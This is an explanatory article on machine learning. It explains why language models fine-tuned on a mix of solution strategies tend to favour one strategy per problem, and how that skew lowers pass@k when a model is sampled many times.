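# Why language models fine-tuned on a mix of strategies still favour one strategy per problem

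## Repeated sampling and the difference between an overall mix and a per-problem mix

Language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems partly by imitating worked solutions. A large collection of these solutions usually contains more than one strategy, such as reasoning in prose or writing and running a short program. Suppose half the solutions in a training set use strategy A and half use strategy B. A model trained on them can also use A in half of its answers overall, yet use only A on some problems and only B on the rest. A hundred attempts at one problem would then all use the same strategy. If that strategy fails on the problem, the other ninety-nine attempts add very little to the first.

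*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that models that had learned to solve number puzzles with two search algorithms still favoured one algorithm per problem. This matters mainly to people who sample a model many times on the same problem.

### Learning from examples and sampling answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on pairs of a problem and an example solution. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token in the example. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was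 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Summed over a solution, the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole solution, given the problem.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes SFT as using cross-entropy on the output conditioned on the input, so the model fits a separate distribution over solutions for each problem. The loss has no term for the share of strategy A across the whole dataset. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning datasets also tend to contain only one or a few solutions per problem. A training set in which half the solutions use strategy A may therefore contain hardly any problems solved with both strategies.

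After training, the model generates an answer by picking each token at random according to its probability. It computes these probabilities from scores, which are first divided by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so answers vary more. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, the four words in a vocabulary have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the most likely word rises to 0.59 and the least likely falls to 0.02, while at temperature 10 all four lie between 0.23 and 0.27.

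Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the less likely tokens, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, the four-word example at temperature 1 loses only its last word, since the first three add up to 0.92. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that the set grows at steps where the model's distribution is flat and shrinks where it is peaked.

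Temperature and top-p can both change how often a strategy turns up. If a model's first token decides between prose and code with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. If the original probabilities are 0.96 and 0.04, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 never selects code, however many samples the user draws. The measured mix of strategies therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so comparisons between models need to use the same settings.

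### Many attempts and one checker

Repeated sampling means drawing many independent answers to the same problem and using a checker to pick out a correct one. The checker can be unit tests for programs or a proof checker for formal mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) divide the method's success into coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, and precision, the ability to find that sample among the wrong ones. One model they tested fixed 15.9% of the software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250 attempts per issue, with the projects' own tests as the checker.

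Most of the gain from repeated sampling requires a reliable checker. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when a majority vote or a learned scoring model picked the final answer. Coverage is still the right measure here, because it shows whether the model can produce a correct answer, regardless of whether anyone can recognise it.

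The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a single sample solves a given problem with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Success rates differ greatly from problem to problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, gives three example problems that a single sample solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples are almost certain to include a solution to the first and have an 84% chance of including one to the second. For the third, the chance is about 5% with ten samples and 39% with a hundred.

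Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate. The standard estimator, from Chen and colleagues, is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the proportion of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Say a model gets 2 out of 10 samples right and the question is pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three samples from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong samples, which leaves 64/120, or 0.53. The tempting shortcut is to put 2/10 into the first formula in place of p, which gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut comes out too low on average, and by an amount that depends on n, so that a model can seem to improve merely because somebody sampled it more. The shortcut in effect draws its k samples with replacement, and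 the same wrong answer can count twice.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short argument for why the estimator is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Any k of the n samples are k independent attempts, so each group of k gives an unbiased estimate, and so does the average over all such groups. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so an unbiased estimate of pass@1,024 requires at least 1,024 samples on every problem.

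For a benchmark with many problems, researchers compute pass@k on each problem and then take the mean, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes. Averaging single-sample accuracy first can give a very different result. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average accuracy is 0.5, and putting that into the formula would predict a pass@10 of 0.999. The true value is 0.5, because no number of attempts helps with the second problem. Average accuracy across problems is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the model retries one of them, and so is the average mix of strategies.

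### Two models with the same overall share

Here, a strategy is a distinct way of solving a problem: an algorithm, a solution format, or the style of a teacher model whose answers served as training data. The definition is useful only when a reader can tell from an answer which strategy produced it. For two strategies, A and B, the per-problem strategy share w_x is the fraction of samples on problem x that use A, and 1 − w_x is the fraction that use B. The overall strategy share is the average of w_x over all problems.

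Here are two invented models, each sampled 20 times on ten problems. The figures are the number of samples that use strategy A.

| Problem | Even model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 11 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **All 200 samples** | **100 (50%)** | **100 (50%)** |

Pooling the 200 answers and counting strategies would show no difference between the models. But if the shares in the table are the true probabilities, two samples on the same problem would use different strategies 48.5% of the time for the even model and 1.9% of the time for the split one.

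If w̄ is the overall share, then w̄(1 − w̄) equals the average of w_x(1 − w_x), which measures mixing within problems, plus the variance of w_x, which measures how much the share differs between problems. The overall share therefore determines the sum of these two terms but not how it is divided between them. Both models have a sum of 0.25, but the even model has 0.2425 within problems and 0.0075 between them, while the split model has 0.0095 within and 0.2405 between.

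A histogram of the per-problem shares shows the division. The horizontal axis runs from w_x = 0 (always B) to w_x = 1 (always A), and each bar's height is the number of problems whose share falls in that range. With three bins of equal width, all ten of the even model's problems fall in the middle bin, while the split model has five in each end bin and none in the middle. A single central peak means that the model mixes strategies on each problem, and a peak at each end means that it mixes them only across problems. Nguyen and colleagues plot such histograms for models trained on equal amounts of prose and code, and find both shapes, depending on how the prose and code solutions were spread over the training problems.

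The histogram is reliable only with enough samples per problem. If a model uses each of two strategies half the time, four samples will all show the same strategy on one problem in eight, which adds misleading bars at the ends of the histogram. With 16 samples, that happens on about one problem in 33,000. The results will still vary somewhat around an even split, but this variation does not indicate skew.

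Per-problem skew means a share w_x close to 0 or 1. Whether it does harm depends on which strategy works, because a single sample succeeds with probability w_x times A's success rate on that problem plus (1 − w_x) times B's. If A solves problem 1 and B does not, the split model's 20 out of 20 is the best possible choice, and the even model wastes half its attempts. This skew is informed, meaning that it favours the strategy that works better on the problem. Uninformed skew is unrelated to which strategy works, and it leaves some problems with almost no attempts using the strategy that would have solved them. Both kinds produce identical histograms, so telling them apart also requires measuring each strategy's success rate on each problem.

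Kirk and colleagues make a similar distinction for variety in general. Per-input diversity is the variety among 16 outputs for the same input, while across-input diversity is the variety among outputs pooled from many inputs, one from each. The split model would score well on across-input diversity and badly on per-input diversity.

### Neighbouring problems with similar names

A skewed overall share is a different fault from skew on individual problems, although the two can occur together. If a model uses A in 95% of all its answers, most of its per-problem shares must be near 1, so a very lopsided total does indicate skew on individual problems. A balanced total does not indicate balance on each problem, as the split model shows. A moderate imbalance is also ambiguous, since an overall share of 70% can come from using A seven times in ten on every problem, or from always using it on seven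 problems in ten and never on the other three. The distinction matters in practice because rejection sampling, which builds training data by keeping only the generated solutions that pass a check, can tilt the overall share towards whichever strategy succeeds more often. Restoring the total to 50/50 corrects that tilt but may leave the skew on each problem in place.

Variety of wording is no guide to variety of strategy either, since twenty solutions can differ in every sentence and all follow the same method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety of wording and variety of meaning separately in the openly released Olmo 3 models, with 16 answers to each prompt. On a story-writing task, training one version to reason at length raised its score for variety of word sequences from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety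 of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Even the meaning score doesn't measure strategy shares, because it compares only the final answers, not the reasoning that led to them. It may therefore miss the difference between two methods that reach the same number. Measuring w_x requires classifying the full solutions by strategy.

The last confusion is between mode collapse and model collapse. Many papers call a strategy a "mode" and speak of mode collapse or diversity collapse when a model's samples concentrate on fewer kinds of output than the data or the task contains. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when each new generation of models trains on more and more text that earlier models produced. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions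 of model collapse across 28 papers. One of them, the disappearance or blurring together of modes in the real data, is sometimes called mode collapse. Per-problem skew can appear after a single round of fine-tuning, and its definition doesn't require the training solutions to come from a model. It also doesn't require any strategy to disappear. The split model still produces A and B in equal numbers, so its pooled output has no missing modes.

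## Theory: why training on a mixture can leave each problem with one strategy

With enough data, cross-entropy training should produce a model close to the even model in the table above, because the loss is lowest when the model's share of each strategy equals the true share on every problem, not just on average. The split model becomes possible when the data are finite and include only one solution per problem.

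### The optimum with unlimited data

Suppose the people who build a training set toss a fair coin for each solution, and write it with strategy A on heads and strategy B on tails. More generally, let s be the probability that a solution to a given problem uses A in the source of the training data, and let w be the probability that the model gives to A on that problem. The expected cross-entropy for the choice of strategy is

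L(w) = −s log w − (1 − s) log(1 − w).

The slope of the loss, −s/w + (1 − s)/(1 − w), is zero only at w = s, and the loss rises on both sides of that point. For the coin toss, s is 0.5 and the minimum loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A model with w = 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.20, and one with w = 0.99 has 2.31. Leaning towards B raises the loss as much as leaning equally far towards A, so a model that leans heavily towards A on half the problems and towards B on the other half has a loss above the minimum on every problem.

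The gap between L(w) and its minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The gap is 0.51 at w = 0.9 and 1.61 at w = 0.99.

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) call losses with this property "proper". They point out that the guarantee concerns the minimum over all possible predictors, whereas training searches a restricted family of models and finds only an approximate minimum.

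The optimum matches s on each problem. If the people who wrote the data prefer A on geometry problems, or if a correctness filter removes more of B's solutions on some problems than on others, then s differs between problems and the best possible model is skewed too. The coin toss is a cleaner test because any skew in the resulting model is an error.

Language models can get close to this optimum when the training data include many answers to each prompt. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on requests for one random number from a stated distribution. One version of the training used ordinary cross-entropy on sampled answers, with 16 fresh draws per prompt in each of two passes through the data. The test included 12 families of distribution that were absent from training, among them the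 Bernoulli distribution (a coin toss with a chosen bias). The distance between the models' samples and the target typically fell by a factor of two to four. A number of a few digits is much simpler than a worked solution, but the result shows that cross-entropy can teach a model to randomise. However, these models saw 32 independent answers to every prompt, and reasoning datasets rarely include nearly that many.

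### The choice happens at one token

A language model generates a solution token by token, with no separate step for choosing a strategy. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and w_x is the sum of these products over all solutions that use A. If every program begins with "import" and no prose solution does, the share of solutions written as code is the probability that the first token is "import". If both kinds begin with "To solve this, we", the choice comes at the next token.

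Later tokens have almost no influence on the share w_x. Once "import" has appeared, the rest of the solution will be a program, so the loss on the remaining tokens trains the model to write good programs but not to write them more or less often. A solution may run to hundreds of tokens, so nearly all the training signal for w_x comes from just one of them, at the position where the strategies diverge.

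A model should be able to represent an even choice at that position. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied whether models are calibrated over classes of answers with the same meaning. When a calibrated model gives 70% of its samples to one meaning, that meaning is correct about 70% of the time. Models with only general pre-training were calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that if the class probabilities were systematically wrong, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, and long training on plentiful data tends to find such adjustments. However, to make a "Paris" answer more likely, a model has to change its first-token probabilities, which requires some internal estimate of which answer it will end up giving. Calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step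 before answering, and after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested answers rather than strategies. Strategies should be an easier case, because a solution's opening words usually determine its strategy and the model doesn't have to predict the result of a long calculation. If so, the skew more likely comes from the fine-tuning data and how closely the model fits them.

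### One solution per problem

A training set might contain each problem once, with one solution whose strategy was chosen by coin toss. A model that gives strategy A a probability of 0.5 on every problem then has a training loss of 0.69 at each choice. It can reduce that loss to nearly zero by memorising which strategy was used for each problem.

The memoriser doesn't have to store each problem separately, because some incidental features of the problems will match the coin tosses by chance. With 20 training problems and 1,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to strategy, such as whether the problem mentions a train or contains an even number, about 41 features on average would predict the strategy, or its opposite, on at least 15 of the 20 problems. Larger training sets make such coincidences rarer for any single feature, but a language model can combine very many features. Nguyen and colleagues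 propose that models pick up spurious cues of this kind when the data don't explain the choice between several valid paths.

A new problem has the same features, so the model applies whatever it learned from them. The strategy then seems to depend on the problem, even though it came from a single random choice.

A cleverer training method could avoid this by detecting that the labels are random, but only if it made some assumption about how strategies relate to problems. If each problem appears only once, a dataset in which a fair coin flip chose each problem's strategy looks exactly like one in which every problem has a fixed correct strategy, distributed with no visible pattern. In the fixed case, a share of 0 or 1 would be right on every problem.

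*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives a precise version of this limit. Its theorem covers confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no label, when the intervals must be valid for every possible data distribution and no input ever repeats. If the true probability is 0.5 for every input and the required confidence is 90%, the intervals must have an average length of at least 0.9, out of a possible 1, however much data is available.

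Barber's result limits what can be guaranteed, but it doesn't prove that a trained model will be skewed. A model that ignores the problem when choosing a strategy would get the 0.5 share exactly right. A method that assumes similar problems have similar shares could also do well if that assumption holds. One solution per problem isn't enough on its own to determine each problem's share, so the outcome depends on which problems the model treats as similar.

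*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that the intervals can shrink once the number of distinct inputs is well below the square of the sample size, because some inputs then appear more than once. For example, 10,000 draws from a million equally likely problems contain about 50 repeated pairs. About half of those pairs will have different strategies if a fair coin picks the strategy on each draw, and none will if each problem has a fixed strategy.

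*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. The method uses two independent responses for every input and trains a model to predict the pair. If seeing one response helps the model predict the other, the model had not already learned the true distribution for that input. *SAGE* (2026), which is about training language models to express their uncertainty in words, makes the related point that one sampled response per prompt cannot show whether it came from a concentrated distribution or a dispersed one.

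Repeating problems also changes which mix of strategies minimises the training loss. If a problem appears with r solutions, the loss on it is lowest when the model's probability of using strategy A equals A's share of those solutions. With one solution, that share is 0 or 1. With two solutions, each assigned a strategy by an independent fair coin toss, the share is 0.5 on about half the problems and 0 or 1 on the rest. If the dataset's builders include one solution of each kind for every problem, the share is always 0.5, and a model that memorises the training set perfectly learns an even mix.

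### A nearest-neighbour toy model

A very simple learner illustrates how the same data can produce either shape of histogram, though real language models do not work this way. Each problem in its training set has one solution, whose strategy was chosen by a fair coin flip. Given a new problem, the learner finds the K most similar training problems and uses strategy A with probability equal to A's share of their solutions.

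With K = 1, the learner copies the strategy of its nearest neighbour, so w_x is always 0 or 1. Half the new problems have a nearest neighbour solved with A and half have one solved with B, so each strategy's overall share is 50%. Perfectly balanced data therefore produces a completely split model.

With larger K, the share is the average of K coin tosses, so its mean is still 0.5 and its standard deviation across problems is 0.5/√K.

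| Neighbours averaged (K) | Standard deviation of w_x | Problems where all K neighbours agree | Chance that two samples use the same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.003% | 53.1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | practically none | 50.5% |

The table does not include the size of the training set. If K stays at 1, a thousand times more data will bring the nearest neighbour closer to the new problem, but that neighbour's strategy will still be the result of one random draw. More data helps only if the learner uses it to average over more neighbours.

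If every training problem instead has two solutions, one with each strategy, each neighbour contributes half a vote to A and half to B, so w_x is 0.5 for any K, including 1. The overall share of A in the data is 50% in both cases, so the entire difference comes from how the solutions are spread over the problems.

For a language model, the closest thing to K is the number of training problems it treats as alike when it chooses a strategy. Johnson and colleagues similarly describe a calibrated model as one that outputs the average of the true probabilities over a group of inputs it doesn't distinguish. Longer training on the same examples plausibly makes these groups smaller, as the model fits details that distinguish the problems, although nobody can directly measure an effective K in a real model.

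Large groups also have a drawback. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heads with 50% probability. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Similarly, a balanced share on every problem can mean that both strategies suit each problem equally well, or that the model can't distinguish problems that suit one strategy from those that suit the other.

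### Image classifiers that reproduce their label noise

Some real neural networks behave much like the nearest-neighbour learner. Nakkiran and Bansal (*Distributional Generalization*, 2020) took 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and labelled each as an animal or an object. They then changed each cat's label to "object" with 30% probability, and trained an image classifier until it made no errors on the training set.

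Since 70% of cats still had the correct label, calling every cat an animal would have been most accurate. The classifier instead called roughly 30% of the cats in new photographs objects, even though it was never told which images were cats. Its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. When Nakkiran and Bansal varied the noise between two classes from 0 to 100%, the share of wrong labels on new images rose roughly in proportion to the noise, with no sudden jump when the wrong label became more common than the correct one.

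This classifier always gives the same answer for a given image, but across all cat images its answers have nearly the same mix as the training labels. The toy model with K = 1 shows the same pattern.

Nakkiran and Bansal generalise this in their feature calibration conjecture. A feature is any way of sorting inputs into groups, such as cats and non-cats, and it counts as distinguishable if the same kind of classifier could learn the sorting from the same number of examples. They conjecture that a classifier with no training errors will reproduce the mix of labels in the data within every group of a distinguishable feature. The effect does not require noise. AlexNet, an older image classifier, was right on only 56.5% of images in the ImageNet collection and often applied the terrier label to the wrong dogs, yet it labelled 20.9% of all dogs as terriers, close to the true figure of 22.4%.

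They prove the conjecture for the learner that copies the label of the nearest training example, under the mild condition that the nearest neighbours of random new inputs themselves look like a random sample of inputs. If the feature is distinguishable, a new cat's nearest neighbour is almost always a cat. The learner therefore copies the label of a more or less random cat from the training data, and 30% of those cats are labelled "object".

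The theorem fails for a learner that takes a majority vote of the K nearest neighbours, because the vote removes the minority label. It holds for a learner that picks one of the K nearest neighbours at random. The toy model uses this rule for every K, so both skewed and balanced shares are compatible with the conjecture. The conjecture constrains the totals within groups that a model can recognise, but not what happens on individual inputs within those groups.

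Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the classifier's final decision on each image, not its probabilities, so the result for each image was necessarily one-sided. A language model can give different answers to the same problem. Applying their result to strategy choice is therefore an inference, and it requires the model to have fitted the choice on its training problems so closely that its probabilities there are near 0 or 1. When training stopped early, the network did not reproduce the full 30% on either the training images or new ones. With more training, it fitted more of the noise, and its errors on new images grew at the same rate. If language models behave similarly, per-problem skew should grow with repeated passes over the same data.

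Nguyen and colleagues' histograms fit the inference. They peak at both ends when each training problem came with one style of solution, and in the middle when each problem came with both.

Nakkiran and Bansal also considered retraining the classifier from scratch on new samples of noisy data. If 20% of dogs in the training data are labelled as cats, they would expect about 20% of the retrained classifiers to call any given dog a cat. For each image, the average over training runs would then roughly match the proportion of labels in the data, even though each run gives the image one fixed answer. Their preliminary experiments support this kind of pattern.

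### Right on average and one-sided in every run

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives a formula that covers this case. The paper measures diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent samples for the same input are identical. For a distribution p with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the collision probability C(p) is p₁² + p₂² + …, so two equally likely strategies give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the model's samples are less varied than the target's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied.

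Imagine many training runs, each with its own sample of data and its own random starting point. The expected ratio over these runs is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p).

The bias of an option is the model's average probability for it over all runs, minus its true probability. Squared bias is the sum of the squares of these differences. Variance is how much the probabilities differ from run to run, summed over the options. Neither can be negative, so they can only raise the ratio. Alignment is twice the sum of each option's true probability times its bias. It is positive if the model on average gives too much probability to common options, and negative if it gives too much to rare ones.

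Suppose two strategies, A and B, each have a true share of 50%, and on some problem half of all training runs produce a model that always uses A, while the other half produce one that always uses B. The average probability of A over the runs is 0.5, so the bias and the alignment are both zero. The variance is 0.25 for each strategy, or 0.5 in total. Dividing this total by C(p) = 0.5 gives 1, so the expected ratio is 1 + 1 = 2, the highest possible value with two equally likely options. Every run has collapsed to one strategy on this problem, even though the runs favour neither strategy on average. In the toy model, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1 + 1/K.

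Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite of collapse. Suppose the true shares are 90% and 10%, and every training run gives 50% to each. The squared bias is 0.32, the alignment is −0.64 and the variance is zero. Since C(p) is 0.82, the ratio is 1 − 0.32/0.82, or 0.61, and the model is more varied than its target. Skobelev and colleagues therefore stress that fine-tuning on a finite sample has no built-in tendency towards collapse. The outcome depends on the model and the data.

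They checked this by training 10,000 small language models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one language, the models started from random weights and were too varied with the smallest training sets but too repetitive with most larger ones. In the other, the models initially favoured a small set of common tokens, and variance and squared bias accounted for most of their excess repetition. With 500 training sequences, their expected ratio was about 4.5.

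An even split between strategies is a special case, however. Skobelev and colleagues note that alignment is exactly zero when the target gives all options equal probability, which leaves only the two terms that raise the ratio. Fine-tuning has no general tendency to collapse, but when the true share is 50%, any error moves the model towards one strategy or the other, because no mix of two strategies is more varied than an even split.

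Better fitting removes the problem in the end. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where q is the model's distribution and KL(p‖q) is the model's excess loss, as defined above. The proof compares pairs of samples, since a collision is an event about a pair. The difference between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the total variation distance between a pair drawn from p and a pair drawn from q, which is the largest gap in the probability that they assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. A pair has twice the divergence of a single sample, so the factors of two cancel.

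The bound also holds when "collision" is measured by a score between 0 and 1 for how similar two solutions are. If the score is 1 for solutions with the same strategy and 0 otherwise, the bound applies directly to strategy shares. Suppose one of two strategies has a true share of 0.5 but a share of 0.9 in the model's solutions. The chance that two samples use the same strategy is then 0.82 instead of 0.5. This gap of 0.32 is within the bound, which allows up to 0.71. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the excess loss has to be below 0.01.

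That figure is for a whole solution, whereas developers usually monitor the average loss per token. In a solution of 300 tokens, a choice that has gone from 50/50 to 90/10 adds 0.51 to the total loss but only 0.0017 to the average, so a model can have an excellent average loss even when its choice of strategy is badly skewed. Skobelev and colleagues make the same point more generally. For a fixed average loss per token, the bound grows with the square root of the length, and it becomes useless when the total excess reaches 1.

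The excess loss in the bound is also measured over the whole population of problems and solutions. When each training problem has only one solution, the training loss where the model chooses a strategy can fall towards zero while the loss on new problems rises. In Skobelev and colleagues' experiments with survey answers and computer programs, more fine-tuning data brought the models' diversity closer to people's, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data a given task needs.

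### How temperature sharpens a tilt

Cross-entropy fits the model's probabilities at temperature 1. Many users sample at lower temperatures, and this enlarges whatever tilt training has left. If a single token decides between two strategies and A has probability w at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

w^(1/T) / (w^(1/T) + (1 − w)^(1/T)).

A temperature of T raises the odds of A against B to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.6, the odds for a share of 0.8 rise from 4 to about 10.1, so the share becomes 0.91. A share of 0.6 becomes 0.66, a share of 0.95 becomes 0.99, and only an exact 50/50 split is unchanged.

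Lowering the temperature can therefore widen a mild spread between problems. In the toy model with K = 16, the standard deviation of w_x rises from 0.125 to about 0.19 when the temperature is lowered to 0.6. Each strategy's overall share stays at 50%, because tilts towards A and towards B grow equally.

The formula assumes that each strategy has one opening token. Temperature acts on individual tokens, so the total share of a strategy that can begin in several ways may change differently. Suppose that prose solutions have six possible first words, each with a probability of 0.1, and code always begins with "import", which has a probability of 0.4. Prose has a 60% share at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 shifts probability from the six less likely words to "import", and the share of prose falls to 37%, making code the more common strategy. Measuring how temperature affects a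 strategy's share therefore requires classifying samples generated at the temperature in use.

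## Theory: what a skewed strategy choice costs when a model is sampled many times

Suppose strategy A solves a certain problem in 20% of attempts, strategy B never solves it, and a user draws ten samples. If the model uses A half the time, at least one sample is correct with probability 0.65. If A's share is either 0.95 or 0.05, with equal chance, that probability averages only 0.49, even though A's expected share is still one half. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan prove that skew of this kind always lowers pass@k when the two strategies have different success rates and the skew is unrelated to which one works.

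### From the strategy share to pass@k

Let a and b be the success rates of A and B on a problem, and let w be A's share of the model's samples. One sample fails with probability

q(w) = 1 − wa − (1 − w)b,

and the formula for pass@k becomes

pass@k(w) = 1 − q(w)^k.

In the example, a share of 0.05 gives a pass@10 of 0.096, a share of 0.5 gives 0.651 and a share of 0.95 gives 0.878. Raising the share from 0.05 to 0.5 adds 0.556, but raising it by the same amount again adds only 0.227. Pass@10 requires only one correct answer, so further attempts with A add less when the model already makes many.

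The curve bends this way whenever a and b differ and k is at least 2. Its second derivative is −k(k − 1)(a − b)²q(w)^(k−2), which is never positive, so pass@k is a concave function of w. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average input:

E[pass@k(w)] ≤ pass@k(E[w]).

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan apply this with E[w] = 1/2. In the example, 0.878 and 0.096 average 0.487, while a steady share of one half gives 0.651, so the skew lowers the average by 0.164.

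A second-order approximation shows what the cost depends on:

cost ≈ ½ k(k − 1)(a − b)² q^(k−2) Var(w),

with q taken at the average share. It gives 0.157 here, close to the exact figure. Mild skew is much cheaper than severe skew, because the cost grows with the variance of the share. The nearest-neighbour learner described earlier, with K = 4, has less than a third of the variance in this example and loses only about 0.05.

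### What an exact split adds

Even if the model always picks A with probability one half, the number of attempts that use A varies by chance. Ten samples contain exactly five A's about 25% of the time and two or fewer about 5% of the time. Drawing k/2 samples from each strategy removes this variation, and the chance that all k samples fail becomes (1 − a)^(k/2)(1 − b)^(k/2).

Taking the samples in pairs shows why an even split is better. Two random draws from the even mixture both fail with probability (1 − (a + b)/2)². With one draw from each strategy, that probability is (1 − a)(1 − b), which is smaller by ((a − b)/2)², so the split fails less often whenever the success rates differ. In the example, a pair fails with probability 0.81 under the random mixture and 0.80 under the split. Over five pairs, this difference raises pass@10 from 0.651 to 0.672.

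At k = 10, removing the skew accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total gain, and splitting the samples exactly between strategies accounts for the rest. With only two samples, the gains are nearly equal, at 0.008 from removing the skew and 0.010 from the exact split. Removing the skew helps even with ordinary sampling, but an exact split requires a way to request each strategy. Mode-conditioning provides this by labelling the training examples or training separate models.

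Better coordination could in principle achieve much more. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) proves that if each sample succeeds with probability p, no way of drawing k samples together can solve the problem with probability above min(1, kp). To reach this ceiling, no two samples can succeed at once. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, suggest giving the attempts complementary strategies to approach it. With p = 0.1 and ten samples, the ceiling is 1. The success probability of 0.67 falls far short of this because the five attempts with A are still independent and can duplicate one another.

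The ceiling is much lower when the model favours the wrong strategy. If A's share is 0.05, each sample succeeds with probability 0.01 and the ceiling for ten samples is 0.10. Independent sampling already reaches 0.096, so coordinating the samples can barely help unless it also raises A's share.

### Why single-sample accuracy hides the loss

Average pass@1 is 10% for the skewed shares, the steady share and the exact split. With skewed shares, a sample succeeds 19% of the time in one case and 1% in the other, which averages to 10%. All three would tie on a benchmark that reports only pass@1.

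In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe pass@k as depending on the average and spread of single-sample success rates across problems. Average pass@2 equals 1 − (1 − μ)² − V, where μ is the mean success rate and V its variance. They found that fine-tuning could raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. However, success rates also vary because some problems are harder than others, so a large variance does not by itself show that the model's choice of strategy is skewed.

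A numerical example from Wu, Bai and colleagues shows that a model with a higher pass@1 can do worse when sampled many times. There are two types of problem, which the model cannot tell apart, and two strategies. Each strategy succeeds 40% of the time on its own type and 2% of the time on the other, and three-quarters of the problems are of the first type. Always using the first strategy gives a pass@1 of 0.305, while picking either strategy at random with equal probability gives 0.21. With ten samples, the first strategy alone gives a pass@10 of 0.79, and the random mix gives 0.91. The best allocation, six attempts with the first strategy and four with the second, gives 0.94.

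*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) gives an exact test for when splitting the attempts beats using either strategy alone. If the first k − 1 attempts all use A, the last one can change the outcome only when they have all failed. The test therefore averages the gap a − b over problems, weighting each by (1 − a)^(k−1). If this average is negative, the last attempt should go to B. Some split beats both pure choices when the average is negative and the corresponding test, starting from all B, shows that an attempt should switch to A. In the two-type example, both conditions first hold at four samples, which matches the threshold that Wu, Bai and colleagues calculate.

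*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve from pass@1 to pass@256, because the two scores can move in opposite directions.

### When the skew favours the better strategy

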